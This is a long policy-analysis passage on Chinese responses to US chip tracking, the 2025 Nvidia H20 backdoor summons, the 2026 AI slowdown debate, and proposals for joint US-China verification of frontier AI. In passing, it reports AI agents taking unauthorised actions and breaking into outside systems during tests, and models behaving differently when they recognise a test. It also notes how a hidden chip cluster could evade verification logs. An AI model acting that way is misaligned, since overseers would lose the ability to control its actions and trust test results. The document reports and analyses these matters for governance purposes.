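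Location checks could benefit other countries. IAPS argues that if officials could verify where chips were, they would have less need for blanket bans and licence requirements. A Malaysian company might well accept a check in return for getting its chips sooner. Chinese companies would not get that benefit from the defence bill, because it would still bar them from getting the best chips.

On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia said that non-American "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software locates chips using signal delays and telemetry, the data that servers send about their own operation. Customers can use the results in BIS audits. Nvidia has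 not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

### The summons of July 2025

The Chinese government's best-known response to location checks concerned the H20, a less powerful version of Nvidia's H100 chip. The US government had stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and then agreed to let them resume. Nvidia responded by ordering 300,000 more from its manufacturer, Reuters reported on 29 July.

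Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which said that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips. In support, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and hand over supporting documents.

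Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Some American commentators and policymakers had proposed building in kill switches to reduce misuse. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes an August statement in which Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia and the Chinese regulator therefore agreed that a kill switch would be dangerous.

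The regulator did not name its American experts, and its statement did not mention any test of an H20. The wording resembles proposals that American researchers had already published. IAPS had written that delay-based checks looked feasible in software, and that regulators might one day lock chips or slow them down remotely. For more on disabling chips, it referred readers to a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, published by the Center for a New American Security. Foster had said in May 2025 that the technical tools existed to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. The regulator may have been referring to any of these or to something else.

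The regulator's claim is about half right as a summary of that writing. IAPS did think that location checks were readily achievable, but it discussed shutdown only as a possibility that depended on future mechanisms, and left the design out of its paper. The paper does not show that Nvidia had built a shutdown system, let alone put one in the H20. Like the regulator, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* uses "mature" for methods that can show where a chip has gone and even restrict where it runs.

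Two other documents help explain the timing. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips and devices and control them remotely. Shortly afterwards the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it told agencies to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The word "existing" gave Chinese officials a reason to ask Nvidia whether its chips could already have such features.

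The summons posed a small legal threat to Nvidia and a much larger commercial one. A summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law, and the fines that Geopolitechs thought might follow would not have exceeded 500,000 yuan for a company. But in 2023 the same regulator had put the American memory-chip maker Micron through a cybersecurity review. Micron failed, and Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. Geopolitechs thought Nvidia would probably face a similar review if Washington kept pushing location checks and the company failed to convince the regulator.

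### The Chinese case for suspicion

Most of the Chinese commentators who publicly discussed the summons were not specialists in hardware security. Asia Times quotes Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist, who argued that Nvidia might have added tracking before any law required it. His evidence was that Nvidia's chips have private storage areas with encrypted contents, so a backdoor was technically possible. This shows only that a backdoor could be hidden there. Chips that sign location checks need protected storage for their keys, but so do chips that do ordinary secure computing.

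Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, had more relevant experience. Asia Times reports an argument, based on Zhou's comments, that somebody could insert malicious code while making, packaging or testing a chip, and that users in China would struggle to find it because so many suppliers and distributors handle the product. The argument is sound, but it applies to almost any imported electronics. Zhou also has a commercial reason to make it, because Qihoo 360 sells security products.

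Chen Kai, a writer based in Fujian province, was more interested in bargaining power. Chen called the H20 a "freak" because it was a downgraded chip, and thought the Trump administration had expected China to be grateful for it and to hand over rare earths in return. Chen suggested that if Beijing opened similar investigations into companies such as Micron, Wall Street would quickly sell their shares. Chen was treating the backdoor question as a weapon in a trade dispute, which gives some support to Americans who suspect that the summons was partly about trade.

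Yao and Li, the only think-tank authors in this group, worried in March 2026 about how the United States would use tracking data under its own law. They do not claim that Nvidia's chips contain a backdoor. If Washington made tracking a condition for buying chips, they argued, American regulators could trace the servers of even a research institute in Europe or Asia and see whether its chips were running. If a chip was then found in the wrong place, the owner could lose its licence exemption.

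Other companies could also face consequences under General Prohibition 10, a part of American export law. Anyone who knows that a controlled item is involved in a violation must not take part in any transaction involving it. A company that maintained the servers could face fines, business restrictions or even criminal charges. Yao and Li's argument would be just as strong if Nvidia's engineers were telling the truth. It is also easier to check than Wang's, because it relies on public law rather than on the undisclosed contents of a chip.

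### Does a location check amount to a backdoor?

The regulator's statement conflated locating, reporting and disabling, which engineers can build as separate functions. To locate a chip, a server sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. Whoever runs the server can then report the result to a company or a government. Disabling the chip requires a mechanism inside it that stops it or slows it down, and a chip can answer the challenge without one.

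The basic check isn't secret either, because the chip's owner has to connect the chip to the server and can refuse. IAPS says the methods it discusses would let owners make claims about location that others could verify, and would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring". On that description, the check isn't a backdoor, because a backdoor works without the owner's agreement.

But the same paper gives Chinese readers reasons to doubt that location verification would stay voluntary. It says regulators should treat chips that stop reporting as suspicious. It also suggests "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify, or limit its links to other chips until the owner gave an explanation. An owner who refused the check would therefore lose some or all use of the chip.

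Region locking also defeats the most obvious defence against a remote shutdown command, which is to disconnect the data centre from the internet so that the command never arrives. If the chip needs a successful location check to keep working, disconnecting it causes the shutdown. Buyers therefore mainly need to know what the chip does when a location check gets no answer.

Buyers cannot easily check for themselves whether a chip has a kill switch. Chip designers generally keep their firmware private and allow only updates that they have signed. An engineer at a Chinese cloud company can watch network traffic for unexpected messages, but cannot read all the code that would act on them. A later update could also add a function that was missing at the time of sale. When Nvidia says that its chips have no kill switch, buyers have to trust that this is true and that the company will not add one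 later.

Nvidia has good reasons to keep its word. If a hidden switch were discovered, the company would lose sales everywhere, not only in China, and it has said publicly that such switches would make its products less safe. The limited hardware evidence also supports Nvidia on the H20. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which according to Voltgrid News work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H20 derives from the older-generation H100, so a tool that tracks chips in 2026 does not show that Nvidia was tracking H20s in 2025.

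Nvidia's assurances about tracking have become less credible. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that finding AI chips after their sale was impossible, according to Asia Times. Nvidia introduced a tracking tool later that year and now plans to require some customers to use it. Huang may have meant that nobody could find the chips with the systems then in use, but Chinese buyers have little reason to interpret his statement so generously.

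Two weeks after the summons, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quoted a Reuters report that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips, which added to the suspicion. The devices were not part of the chips, and officials used them only where they saw a high risk of smuggling, so the report does not support the claim about the H20. But it does show that the US government was willing to track AI hardware without telling the buyer, which weakens the reply that "the company would have told us".

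The US government reasons the same way when it is the buyer. In 2019 it acted against Huawei's network equipment out of concern about backdoors, despite Huawei's assurances. If an American agency can refuse a Chinese router because it cannot be sure what the firmware does, a Chinese agency can refuse an American chip on the same grounds. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about what to buy, but it does not prove that either product has a backdoor.

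The strongest version of the Chinese argument is therefore about trust and dependence, and it can be made without any claim about what is in the H20. Independent engineers could reduce the problem by examining the firmware, checking that the chips run that version, and confirming that no later update can disable a chip. To allow this, Nvidia would have to reveal closely guarded code to people both governments trusted.

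Inspections would avoid the firmware problem, and the committee's version of the Chip Security Act allows them, but Yao and Li's objection about the host country's sovereignty would still apply. A government that rejects both methods will struggle to show where its chips are, and American officials will probably treat that as a reason to let it buy fewer.

### Location checks on equal terms

Yao and Li criticise American reviews for their "one-way transparency", which suggests that a two-way arrangement would remove at least one of their complaints. But they do not say whether they would accept location checks if China's own chips and regulators took part. Wang and Chen do not discuss the idea either in the passages that Asia Times quotes. Other Chinese authors may have discussed it, so these few are weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general.

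The method does not need an American operator. Any server in a known place can time a chip's reply, and the server's operator can check the signature without the chip's secret key. Chinese and American regulators could each run some of the servers, and Huawei could build the same function into its AI chips. Each government could then compare its measurements with the other's instead of relying on a contractor that only BIS had approved.

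Coverage would be the hardest part of the bargain to make equal. The Chip Security Act applies to chips exported from the United States, and a Chinese law that copied it would apply to chips exported from China. Because Chinese companies export very few AI chips, Beijing would learn almost nothing from matching rules, while Washington would learn where American chips are all over the world.

A fairer exchange would have to include chips that are never exported, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes. American data centres would also answer timed challenges, and the Chinese government would receive some of the results. This mutual monitoring would demand much more of both governments than a law against smuggling.

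The two sides would also have to agree on what happens when a chip doesn't respond to a location check. If the owner is questioned and perhaps visited by a joint team, a Chinese regulator could treat the check as a source of evidence. If the chip shuts down, the regulator would have the same fear that led to the 2025 summons, whoever runs the servers. A reciprocal agreement would therefore need to explicitly ban remote disablement and give Chinese engineers some way to confirm that the chips comply.

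## Why many Chinese analysts doubt the safety rationale

Chinese objections to chip tracking stem from distrust of whoever runs the checks. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, gives a general reason for that distrust in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), arguing that American AI policy used to be mainly about safety and is now mainly about strategic competition. The article first appeared in the *South China Morning Post* on 22 April, so it addresses foreign readers.

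Xiao's example is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Developers use it widely, its legal status is unclear, and American companies have used similar methods on one another. But a committee of the House of Representatives had just accused China of stealing frontier AI capabilities, and some American policymakers and companies were warning that hackers, propagandists or armies could use distilled models. In Xiao's view, a question about engineering and intellectual property had become one of national security. Xiao says the accusations shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not", but doesn't say they are false.

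Xiao thinks American officials still talk about safety but increasingly mix it with national security, and that governance is now partly about "managing strategic advantage". Xiao fears that security narratives will become "tools of exclusion", and that standards, regulations and capability controls will serve mainly to raise barriers. Developing countries would then have to accept the rules of a few foreign companies or spend years building their own systems.

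The article mentions computing power once, as part of the AI industry that China should build, and does not discuss compute rules such as thresholds, customer checks or chip tracking. Xiao describes the earlier American concern as being about "ethical risks and algorithmic harms", which leaves out the catastrophic risks that most compute proposals address. A government could lose interest in biased algorithms and still worry about a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

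The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China in October 2022, a year before Biden's executive order set the first compute threshold. This sequence counts against Xiao's account of a shift from safety to rivalry, since rivalry was shaping compute policy first. But it would do little to reassure a Chinese reader, because Washington was already restricting China when the safety proposals appeared.

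### The argument in steps

Xiao's article and the older literature on chips support a general argument for the containment reading:

1. Computing power is a source of national power, and the United States and its allies control the most important parts of the supply.
2. Washington has used that control to hold China back, and American officials have said that they want as large a lead as possible.
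3. American officials and companies decide for themselves what counts as a safety or security risk, and can widen the definition when it suits them.
4. The measures they propose in the name of safety would cost China more than the United States, or would keep the United States ahead.

Therefore, the main purpose or effect of these measures is to contain China, and the safety explanation deserves little weight.

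No single author makes the whole argument. The first three premises are about the United States in general, so an analyst who accepts them can apply them to any new proposal without reading it closely. The strength of the fourth depends on what each proposal contains. It was weak for the reporting thresholds, which placed obligations on American companies, but strong for the chip bills that Congress is attaching to the defence bill.

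### Chips as leverage

The claims about American power and intentions come from strategic studies. Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, makes them most fully in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (roughly, "American chip suppression of China from a geo-technology perspective", 2023). He argues that a country's technological level increasingly determines its power, that large technology companies now affect the balance between states, and that governments build alliances around technology.

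According to Zhao's figures, American companies had 47 percent of the world chip market in 2020 and mainland Chinese companies had 5 percent. The United States also held most of the core intellectual property and dominated chip design. It was vulnerable in manufacturing because it imported about 90 percent of its advanced chips from Taiwan, but China depended on foreign suppliers for both the best chips and the machines to make them.

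The evidence about US intentions comes largely from American sources. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should widen its technological lead as far as possible rather than merely stay ahead. Zhao took this as a sign that Washington might try to reverse progress China had already made. The chip controls followed the next month. Zhao cites Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, a European trade economist, who thought the controls broke with an older American principle of keeping the United States and its allies one or two generations ahead.

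Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the A800, to meet the new limits, and the Commerce Department began planning tighter ones. Chinese buyers learned that complying with an American limit did not guarantee access for long. That experience is relevant to any safety scheme that offers chips in return for good behaviour.

Zhao also reported in 2023 that Washington was considering limits on cloud services for Chinese users, to stop them from getting round the chip controls. Months later, the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for cloud providers, explaining them mainly as a defence against hackers. Zhao's readers would have recognised the proposal as the expected next step against China.

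Zhao lists "AI governance risk" with "digital authoritarianism" and "economic coercion" as causes that Washington uses to bring allies into a "so-called democratic technology alliance". Zhao's quotation marks around "AI governance risk" make the scepticism plain. But a danger that is useful for building an alliance can still be real, and governments usually build alliances around dangers they believe in.

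### The power to say what counts as a risk

In *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, a Biden-era article translated by CSIS, two Chinese economists offer a more explicit theory of how justifications work. They divide "technology power" into three parts. Technological power comes from being ahead in technology. Institutional power is influence over standards and international rules. Interpretative power is the ability to make a country's actions look legitimate, and it "endorses" the other two.

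Their examples of interpretative power are phrases such as "fair trade" and issues such as human rights, but the theory also applies easily to AI safety. If a government can persuade others that an untracked chip endangers everyone, a rule that favours its own industry will seem to serve the public interest.

The economists also describe the policy of "small yard, high fence", under which Washington protects a limited set of technologies very strictly. They cite the American analyst Samm Sacks, who suggested in 2019 that a technology should be protected if it is closely related to military use, relatively scarce in China, and one in which the United States leads. Only the military criterion is about danger. The other two depend on which country is ahead, so a technology could lose its protection because China had caught up, even if it had become no safer. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations,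 by contrast, applies regardless of which country reaches it first.

### "Compute monopoly"

In *Impact and Governance Strategies of Artificial Intelligence on Global Industrial Chain Security* (2024), Yang Miaoxin, Zhang Shenglan and Li Qing of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies write that a few developed countries hold more than half of the world's high-performance computing resources, and call this a "compute monopoly".

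They expect the monopoly to do harm in several ways. Countries without enough compute cannot develop their own technology, so they depend on those that have it. A political dispute or a cyberattack can then interrupt production far away. The countries in control can also use exclusive technical standards, export limits or high prices to keep others out of the market. Governments that fear this will build their own supply, which duplicates effort and splits the industry into incompatible systems. The analysts cite American limits on high-performance chips and cloud services as evidence that such suppression has already begun.

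Their estimate that China is short about 120 million servers a year cannot be right, because manufacturers ship far fewer than that worldwide. The argument about dependence does not rest on this figure, since the export controls are public and China's difficulty in buying the best chips is not in doubt.

Although the article is very critical of control over compute, its remedy is a multilateral framework in which countries would share compute under common rules on how it is allocated, used and managed. Richer countries would offer developing ones cheap loans, donated equipment and training. This is compute governance too, because governments would have a say in who gets computing power. But the aim is to spread compute more widely, whereas a Western proposal typically aims to watch or restrict the largest users.

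A more recent article in a South China Normal University journal, *Paradigm Reconstruction of Global Computing Power Governance*, also uses the term "compute governance" mainly for problems of distribution. It attributes missing rules, split technical systems and unequal development to the economics of the technology, the pursuit of profit, and geopolitics. American policy is at most part of this explanation. The article's proposed solutions include open technical standards and cooperation on low-carbon computing.

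These authors mostly use the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", to mean security of supply. Yang Miaoxin and colleagues worry about a country losing access to compute, while Western safety researchers worry about someone using a great deal of it without supervision. A chip restriction can therefore cause the first problem while reducing the second.

CICIR's position is harder to establish. One search for its researchers' writings on this argument found nothing, but it did not cover the institute's website or its journal *现代国际关系* (*Contemporary International Relations*), so relevant work may well exist. The closest text is an article in the Fudan series in which Li Yan warns against defining national security too broadly but also calls for binding red lines on dangerous models. On that evidence, Li accepts much of the suspicion but does not conclude that safety rules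 are a pretext.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Chinese analysts a new proposal to judge when he published an essay arguing that leading AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported the proposal.

According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also wanted Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, act against smugglers, and limit the remote use of foreign data centres. He wanted any slowdown by democratic countries to be limited enough to preserve the American lead. Because his essay openly combined a safety proposal with a plan to keep China behind, Chinese analysts could read it as containment without assuming hidden motives.

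An article about American chip sales on the website of Fudan University's AI governance centre reproduces a 14 May post in which Anthropic called for measures to slow China's AI development. The article describes the Washington debate as a "binary logic" of keeping American dominance and stopping China from catching up. It treats the approval of some chip sales as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a reliable supply of advanced compute.

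Most of the expert comment from September comes from three reports in *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper: Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026); Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026); and the newspaper's own investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). The table lists each expert's main objection and whether the quoted remarks deal with compute.

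| Expert | Institution or field | Main objection | Compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Xiaorong | Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute | Companies in the lead want to turn it into lasting barriers for others | Yes, as spending |
| Liu Dian | China Institute, Fudan University | Tests and audits would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders | No |
| Wang Peng | Beijing Academy of Social Sciences | The real fight is over who writes the industry's rules | No |
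| Liang Huaixin | University of International Business and Economics | Talk of safety covers a wish to preserve American dominance | No |
| Xin Qiang | Center for American Studies, Fudan University | Governance should not lock in existing advantages | No |
| Ma Jihua | Telecoms industry analyst | Companies want others to slow down while they keep going | No |
| Li Yong | China Association of International Trade | Companies need an excuse because their investments have not given them a decisive lead | No |
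| Zhou Mi | Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation | Americans assume that others would treat them as they treat others | No |

The reporters, not the experts, bring up Amodei's support for chip controls. *Global Times* quotes none of the eight experts on compute thresholds, customer checks or location verification. The newspaper chose whom to interview and which remarks to print, and most of the experts are not AI safety specialists. Their comments are therefore good evidence of which arguments are circulating, but not of how common each view is among Chinese researchers.

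The *Global Times* reporters argue that Anthropic does not behave like a company that believes in slowing down. As evidence, they list its commitments to buy computing power: $35 billion to Lambda, $45 billion to Nscale, more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. Zhang mentions the spending on compute only while discussing Anthropic's plans to go public. Zhang thinks the call for a slowdown suited those plans because the company could present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership.

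The spending does not prove insincerity, because Anthropic needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train new models. It could buy more computing power and still delay training its next model. A more serious objection is that a slowdown in training would not reduce the stock of chips. When the slowdown ended, the companies with the most compute could speed up fastest, and under Amodei's plan Chinese companies would have been unable to buy the best chips in the meantime.

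Ma predicted that no company would slow down, but by the end of November both Amodei and Altman had said that their companies had. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic postponed the start of its next frontier training run by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It used the time to protect its model weights better, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Ma's prediction was too sweeping, although six weeks is short and a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

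The companies also face suspicion in the United States. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, told them to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, and *Global Times* quoted the remark with approval.

Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, rejected a slowdown for a different reason. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports his view that Chinese AI companies cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones describe and should therefore develop faster. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if they did. But Xu's argument does not depend on American bad faith. It implies that companies face these risks only once their models are advanced enough, and that Chinese companies will therefore face them later.

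### The Hong Kong forum

The debate continued on 2 December at a Hong Kong forum on AI cooperation and governance, among people closer to Chinese policymaking. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore hosted the forum, according to Xinhua, the state news agency, whose report covers the speeches but not the panel on slowing AI. The *South China Morning Post* reported on the panel the next day, and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Faisal and Kanchwala, 2026) relays that report.

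Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gao said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold it back over one worry or another. Gao would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or change their own objectives.

This exception is narrow, but it covers the danger that worried Amodei most. Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help, and the panellists agreed that the industry already has to deal with it. A system that rewrites its own goals would cross Gao's line. Gao and Amodei therefore disagree less about which systems are dangerous than about whether to slow everyone down before such a system appears.

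Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace, and wanted evidence and market forces to decide instead. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison supports more regulation than Gong's other remarks suggest. An aviation authority must certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and can ground every aircraft of that type after a crash. Gong did call for companies to be required to report AI incidents, which would give regulators some of the evidence they need for such decisions.

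Xue Lan, the head of I-AIIG at Tsinghua, chaired the discussion and was more cautious. Xue warned that the companies with the most advanced models might not know in advance when one would exceed the limits they had set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's approach, because a regulator cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them beforehand. It is also one of the main reasons Heim and others want a trigger based on training compute, which a developer knows before training begins.

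Neither account reports Xue drawing that conclusion or any panellist discussing compute, chips or export controls. Both accounts are second-hand, so they could have left out a remark about chips. Still, the reported disagreement in Hong Kong was about pace, evidence and who should decide, and containment was less prominent than in *Global Times*.

### Where the argument for containment falls short

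A measure can serve both rivalry and safety. A limit on remote access to chips might slow a Chinese competitor and also stop a criminal group from training a dangerous model, depending on whom it covers. An official may want both results, so evidence of one motive does not show that the other is insincere. Rhodium attributes to Anthropic and others the view that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and on that view the two aims are inseparable.

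Several Chinese authors accept that the aims can coexist. The two economists concede that American-backed rules partly reflect real needs for technological and social progress, though they think the rules mainly serve American interests. Xiao wants a balance between security and openness, and thinks growing rivalry makes talks on military AI and infrastructure security more urgent. Qi Haotian's *超越二元论* (2025), from Peking University, rejects a simple choice between competition and cooperation. Qi uses the size of a risk and how easily people can identify it to sort relations between countries into four types: joint regulation, shared development, an arms race, and cautious separation. Qi also expects countries that judge a risk differently to differ in their willingness to cooperate, as the Hong Kong panel and Amodei evidently do.

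*超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), by the Fudan professor Cai Cuihong, calls the US-China relationship "symbiotic competition". Cai argues that AI intensifies the struggle over technology and standards, but that shared dangers, linked supply chains and contacts between researchers restrain it. Cai still criticizes Washington. In *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power", 2026), Cai and Wang Yibo describe a shift in American AI strategy much like the one in Xiao's article.

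Proposals that bind American companies are also hard to reconcile with the argument. In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could deploy new AI capabilities, and an American safety body with the power to block dangerous advances. A slowdown that covered only American companies would help Chinese ones catch up. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium for this reason.

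The experts in Qi Xijia's *Global Times* report say that the call to slow down and the refusal to do so both aim to contain China. By that standard, almost any American policy would seem to count as containment. The reading is more convincing when applied separately to each part of Amodei's plan. The limits on American companies would narrow their lead, while the ban on chip sales would protect it, so a Chinese analyst can reasonably welcome the limits and reject the ban.

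Liu Dian's objection does apply to rules that bind everyone, since a rich company can afford tests and audits more easily than a start-up. Legislators can design the law to address much of this problem. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for large companies.

In their quoted remarks, the *Global Times* experts do not acknowledge that some of Amodei's proposals would hold back American companies. Cheng Ying of CAICT came closer in the 2024 Beihang symposium, treating the American reporting rule as a sensible limit on powerful models. That rule did not mention China, which probably made the point easier to accept.

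Finally, a risk may be real even if those warning about it have a bad motive, such as profit. Chinese sources grant this point more freely than any other, even in *Global Times*. Chen writes that declaring a winner in the AI race clearly would not make the shared risks disappear. Chen's report describes the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. Xin Qiang complains in the same report that Washington's preoccupation with China is pushing safety and long-term risks aside, a criticism that makes sense only if those risks matter.

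In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai describe American policy under Trump as centred on national security, increasingly organised around sanctions and stripped of ethical concerns. But they still see plenty of room for the two countries to work together on AI safety, international standards and preventing the spread of AI weapons, and they recommend joint research on risks and arrangements for managing crises. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by an American institute known for its warnings about AI, is another sign that people can distrust Washington and still worry about the dangers of AI.

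Chip controls may increase the risk they are supposed to reduce. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites industry observers who say that many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have focused on making their models more capable. If so, withholding chips would make Chinese models less safe as well as weaker. A defender of the controls could reply that a weaker model can do less harm. Which effect is larger depends on how much of any extra compute the developers would spend on safety, which is uncertain.

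Much of what is known about dangerous behaviour in the most advanced American models comes from the companies that built them, and these companies also want China to have fewer chips. When outsiders cannot check the evidence, it is reasonable for a Chinese researcher to discount the companies' warnings somewhat. Gong's proposal for mandatory incident reports would help, as would tests by people with no stake in the result. If a Chinese laboratory found the same behaviour in its own models, it would not have to rely on Amodei's account.

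## Verification arrangements that China might join

Independent tests could reduce some Chinese suspicion of American warnings about AI, and some American suspicion of Chinese promises. Dong Ting, an associate professor at CISS in Tsinghua University, makes a detailed case for such tests in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong accepts much of the view that Western proposals aim to contain China, but treats it as a reason to help build verification rather than to stay out of it.

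### Verification before trust

Dong says that frontier models pose real risks in cyber, biological and chemical security. On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm, but Dong takes them as a sign of how hard it is to control increasingly capable systems.

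The complaint is about who decides which models are dangerous. Dong's example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which selected institutions could use in April and the wider public only later. It was classified as potentially catastrophic mostly under standards that American institutions had written for American products. Outsiders learned little about whether Anthropic had assessed the model alone or with those institutions. In Dong's view, decisions about access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

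Dong concludes that some AI safety terms now also serve industrial policy, including "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), "responsible scaling" (tightening safeguards as models improve) and "frontier threshold". Dong says these terms shield chosen companies, control access to markets and give export controls "a respectable name".

"Frontier threshold" could refer to a compute threshold, a capability threshold or both. In 2024, Cheng Ying of CAICT treated the American reporting threshold as an example of restraint, so Dong's remark may show that opinion has hardened. But Dong gives no example of a threshold that kept a Chinese company out of a market. The Mythos example, which concerns access to a finished model, supports the charge of industrial policy much better.

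Dong then explains that cooperation keeps stalling because Beijing and Washington harden each other's positions. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge that no outsider can check, even if it is sincere.

Dong thinks cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, contrary to the usual advice, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not wait for trust before pursuing arms control in the Cold War. They used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

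A Chinese academic loses nothing by criticising Washington in English, as Dong does, so the article's other points are more significant. Dong accepts that unverified pledges give Americans good reason for doubt, and wants AI verification to be as adversarial as arms control, which assumed that states might cheat. Such a system would have to treat China as a possible cheat too.

### What Dong's tools can prove

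Dong proposes several kinds of evidence. Before a developer releases a model, third parties would run repeatable tests of its ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Mathematical proofs could show whether some of the code a model writes behaves as claimed. Cryptography could let an outsider confirm that something had happened without seeing the model's weights or data.

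Tamper-evident records usually rely on a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, and the operator regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider. If the operator rewrites an old entry, every hash after it changes and no longer matches the outsider's copy. The outsider can detect the change without seeing the log's contents.

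A developer can protect its weights in a similar way by giving the outsider a hash of them before a test, which commits the developer to one version of the model. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, can then establish that a particular answer came from that version. The developer cannot secretly substitute a safer model for the test, and the tester never sees the weights. Such proofs take far more computing than running the model, so a practical scheme would probably check only a sample of answers.

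These tools work well for a system that a developer has agreed to expose to them, but they do not show that the developer has no other system. A company could keep a perfect log for one cluster of chips while training an undeclared model on a second cluster in another city, and an outsider reading the log would not learn about that model.

Compute governance addresses this gap, because an inspector who can account for nearly all of a country's AI chips can ask what each large group of them is used for. Dong neither proposes nor rejects counting and locating chips. Dong's Cold War examples could support such a proposal, since countries used seismic stations and satellites to look for activity that other governments had not declared.

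Dong ends by saying that verification must be continuous, independent and "jointly designed". In Dong's view, a one-off certificate is worth little because developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong expects the two sides to keep arguing about where to draw red lines and where test data comes from, but wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to start work anyway. Existing compute proposals most clearly fail the joint design condition, since Chinese engineers had no part in designing any of them.

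### A joint paper from November 2026

Three months later, Chinese and Western researchers published a paper of the kind Dong had asked for. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between countries to explore what the United States and China could check about each other's AI, and the limits of those checks. The Safe AI Forum, a US-based organisation that arranges talks between scientists, released it on 24 November.

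The paper has twelve authors. In 2025, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai had already recommended joint research on risks. The forum's page doesn't list affiliations. Wang Dong is probably the Peking University professor who studies US-China relations, but the institutions of Song Yuxin and Zhang Xueyu are unclear. The Western authors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter.

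According to the abstract, the first step is to turn a goal for AI governance into a concrete claim that somebody can check. For example, the goal "Dangerous models should be under control" could become the claim "This company trained no model above 10²⁶ FLOP last year without an outside test." An inspector can say what evidence would disprove that claim.

Shih and colleagues then discuss three complementary ways to check a claim: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The abstract does not define them, but work by other researchers suggests how each would apply to the claim about a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

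Auditors could read a company's records and interview its engineers, and a law could protect employees who report a hidden training run. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its mechanisms and warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. But an American inspector would have to trust the auditors, and a whistleblower would face very different risks in Beijing than in California.

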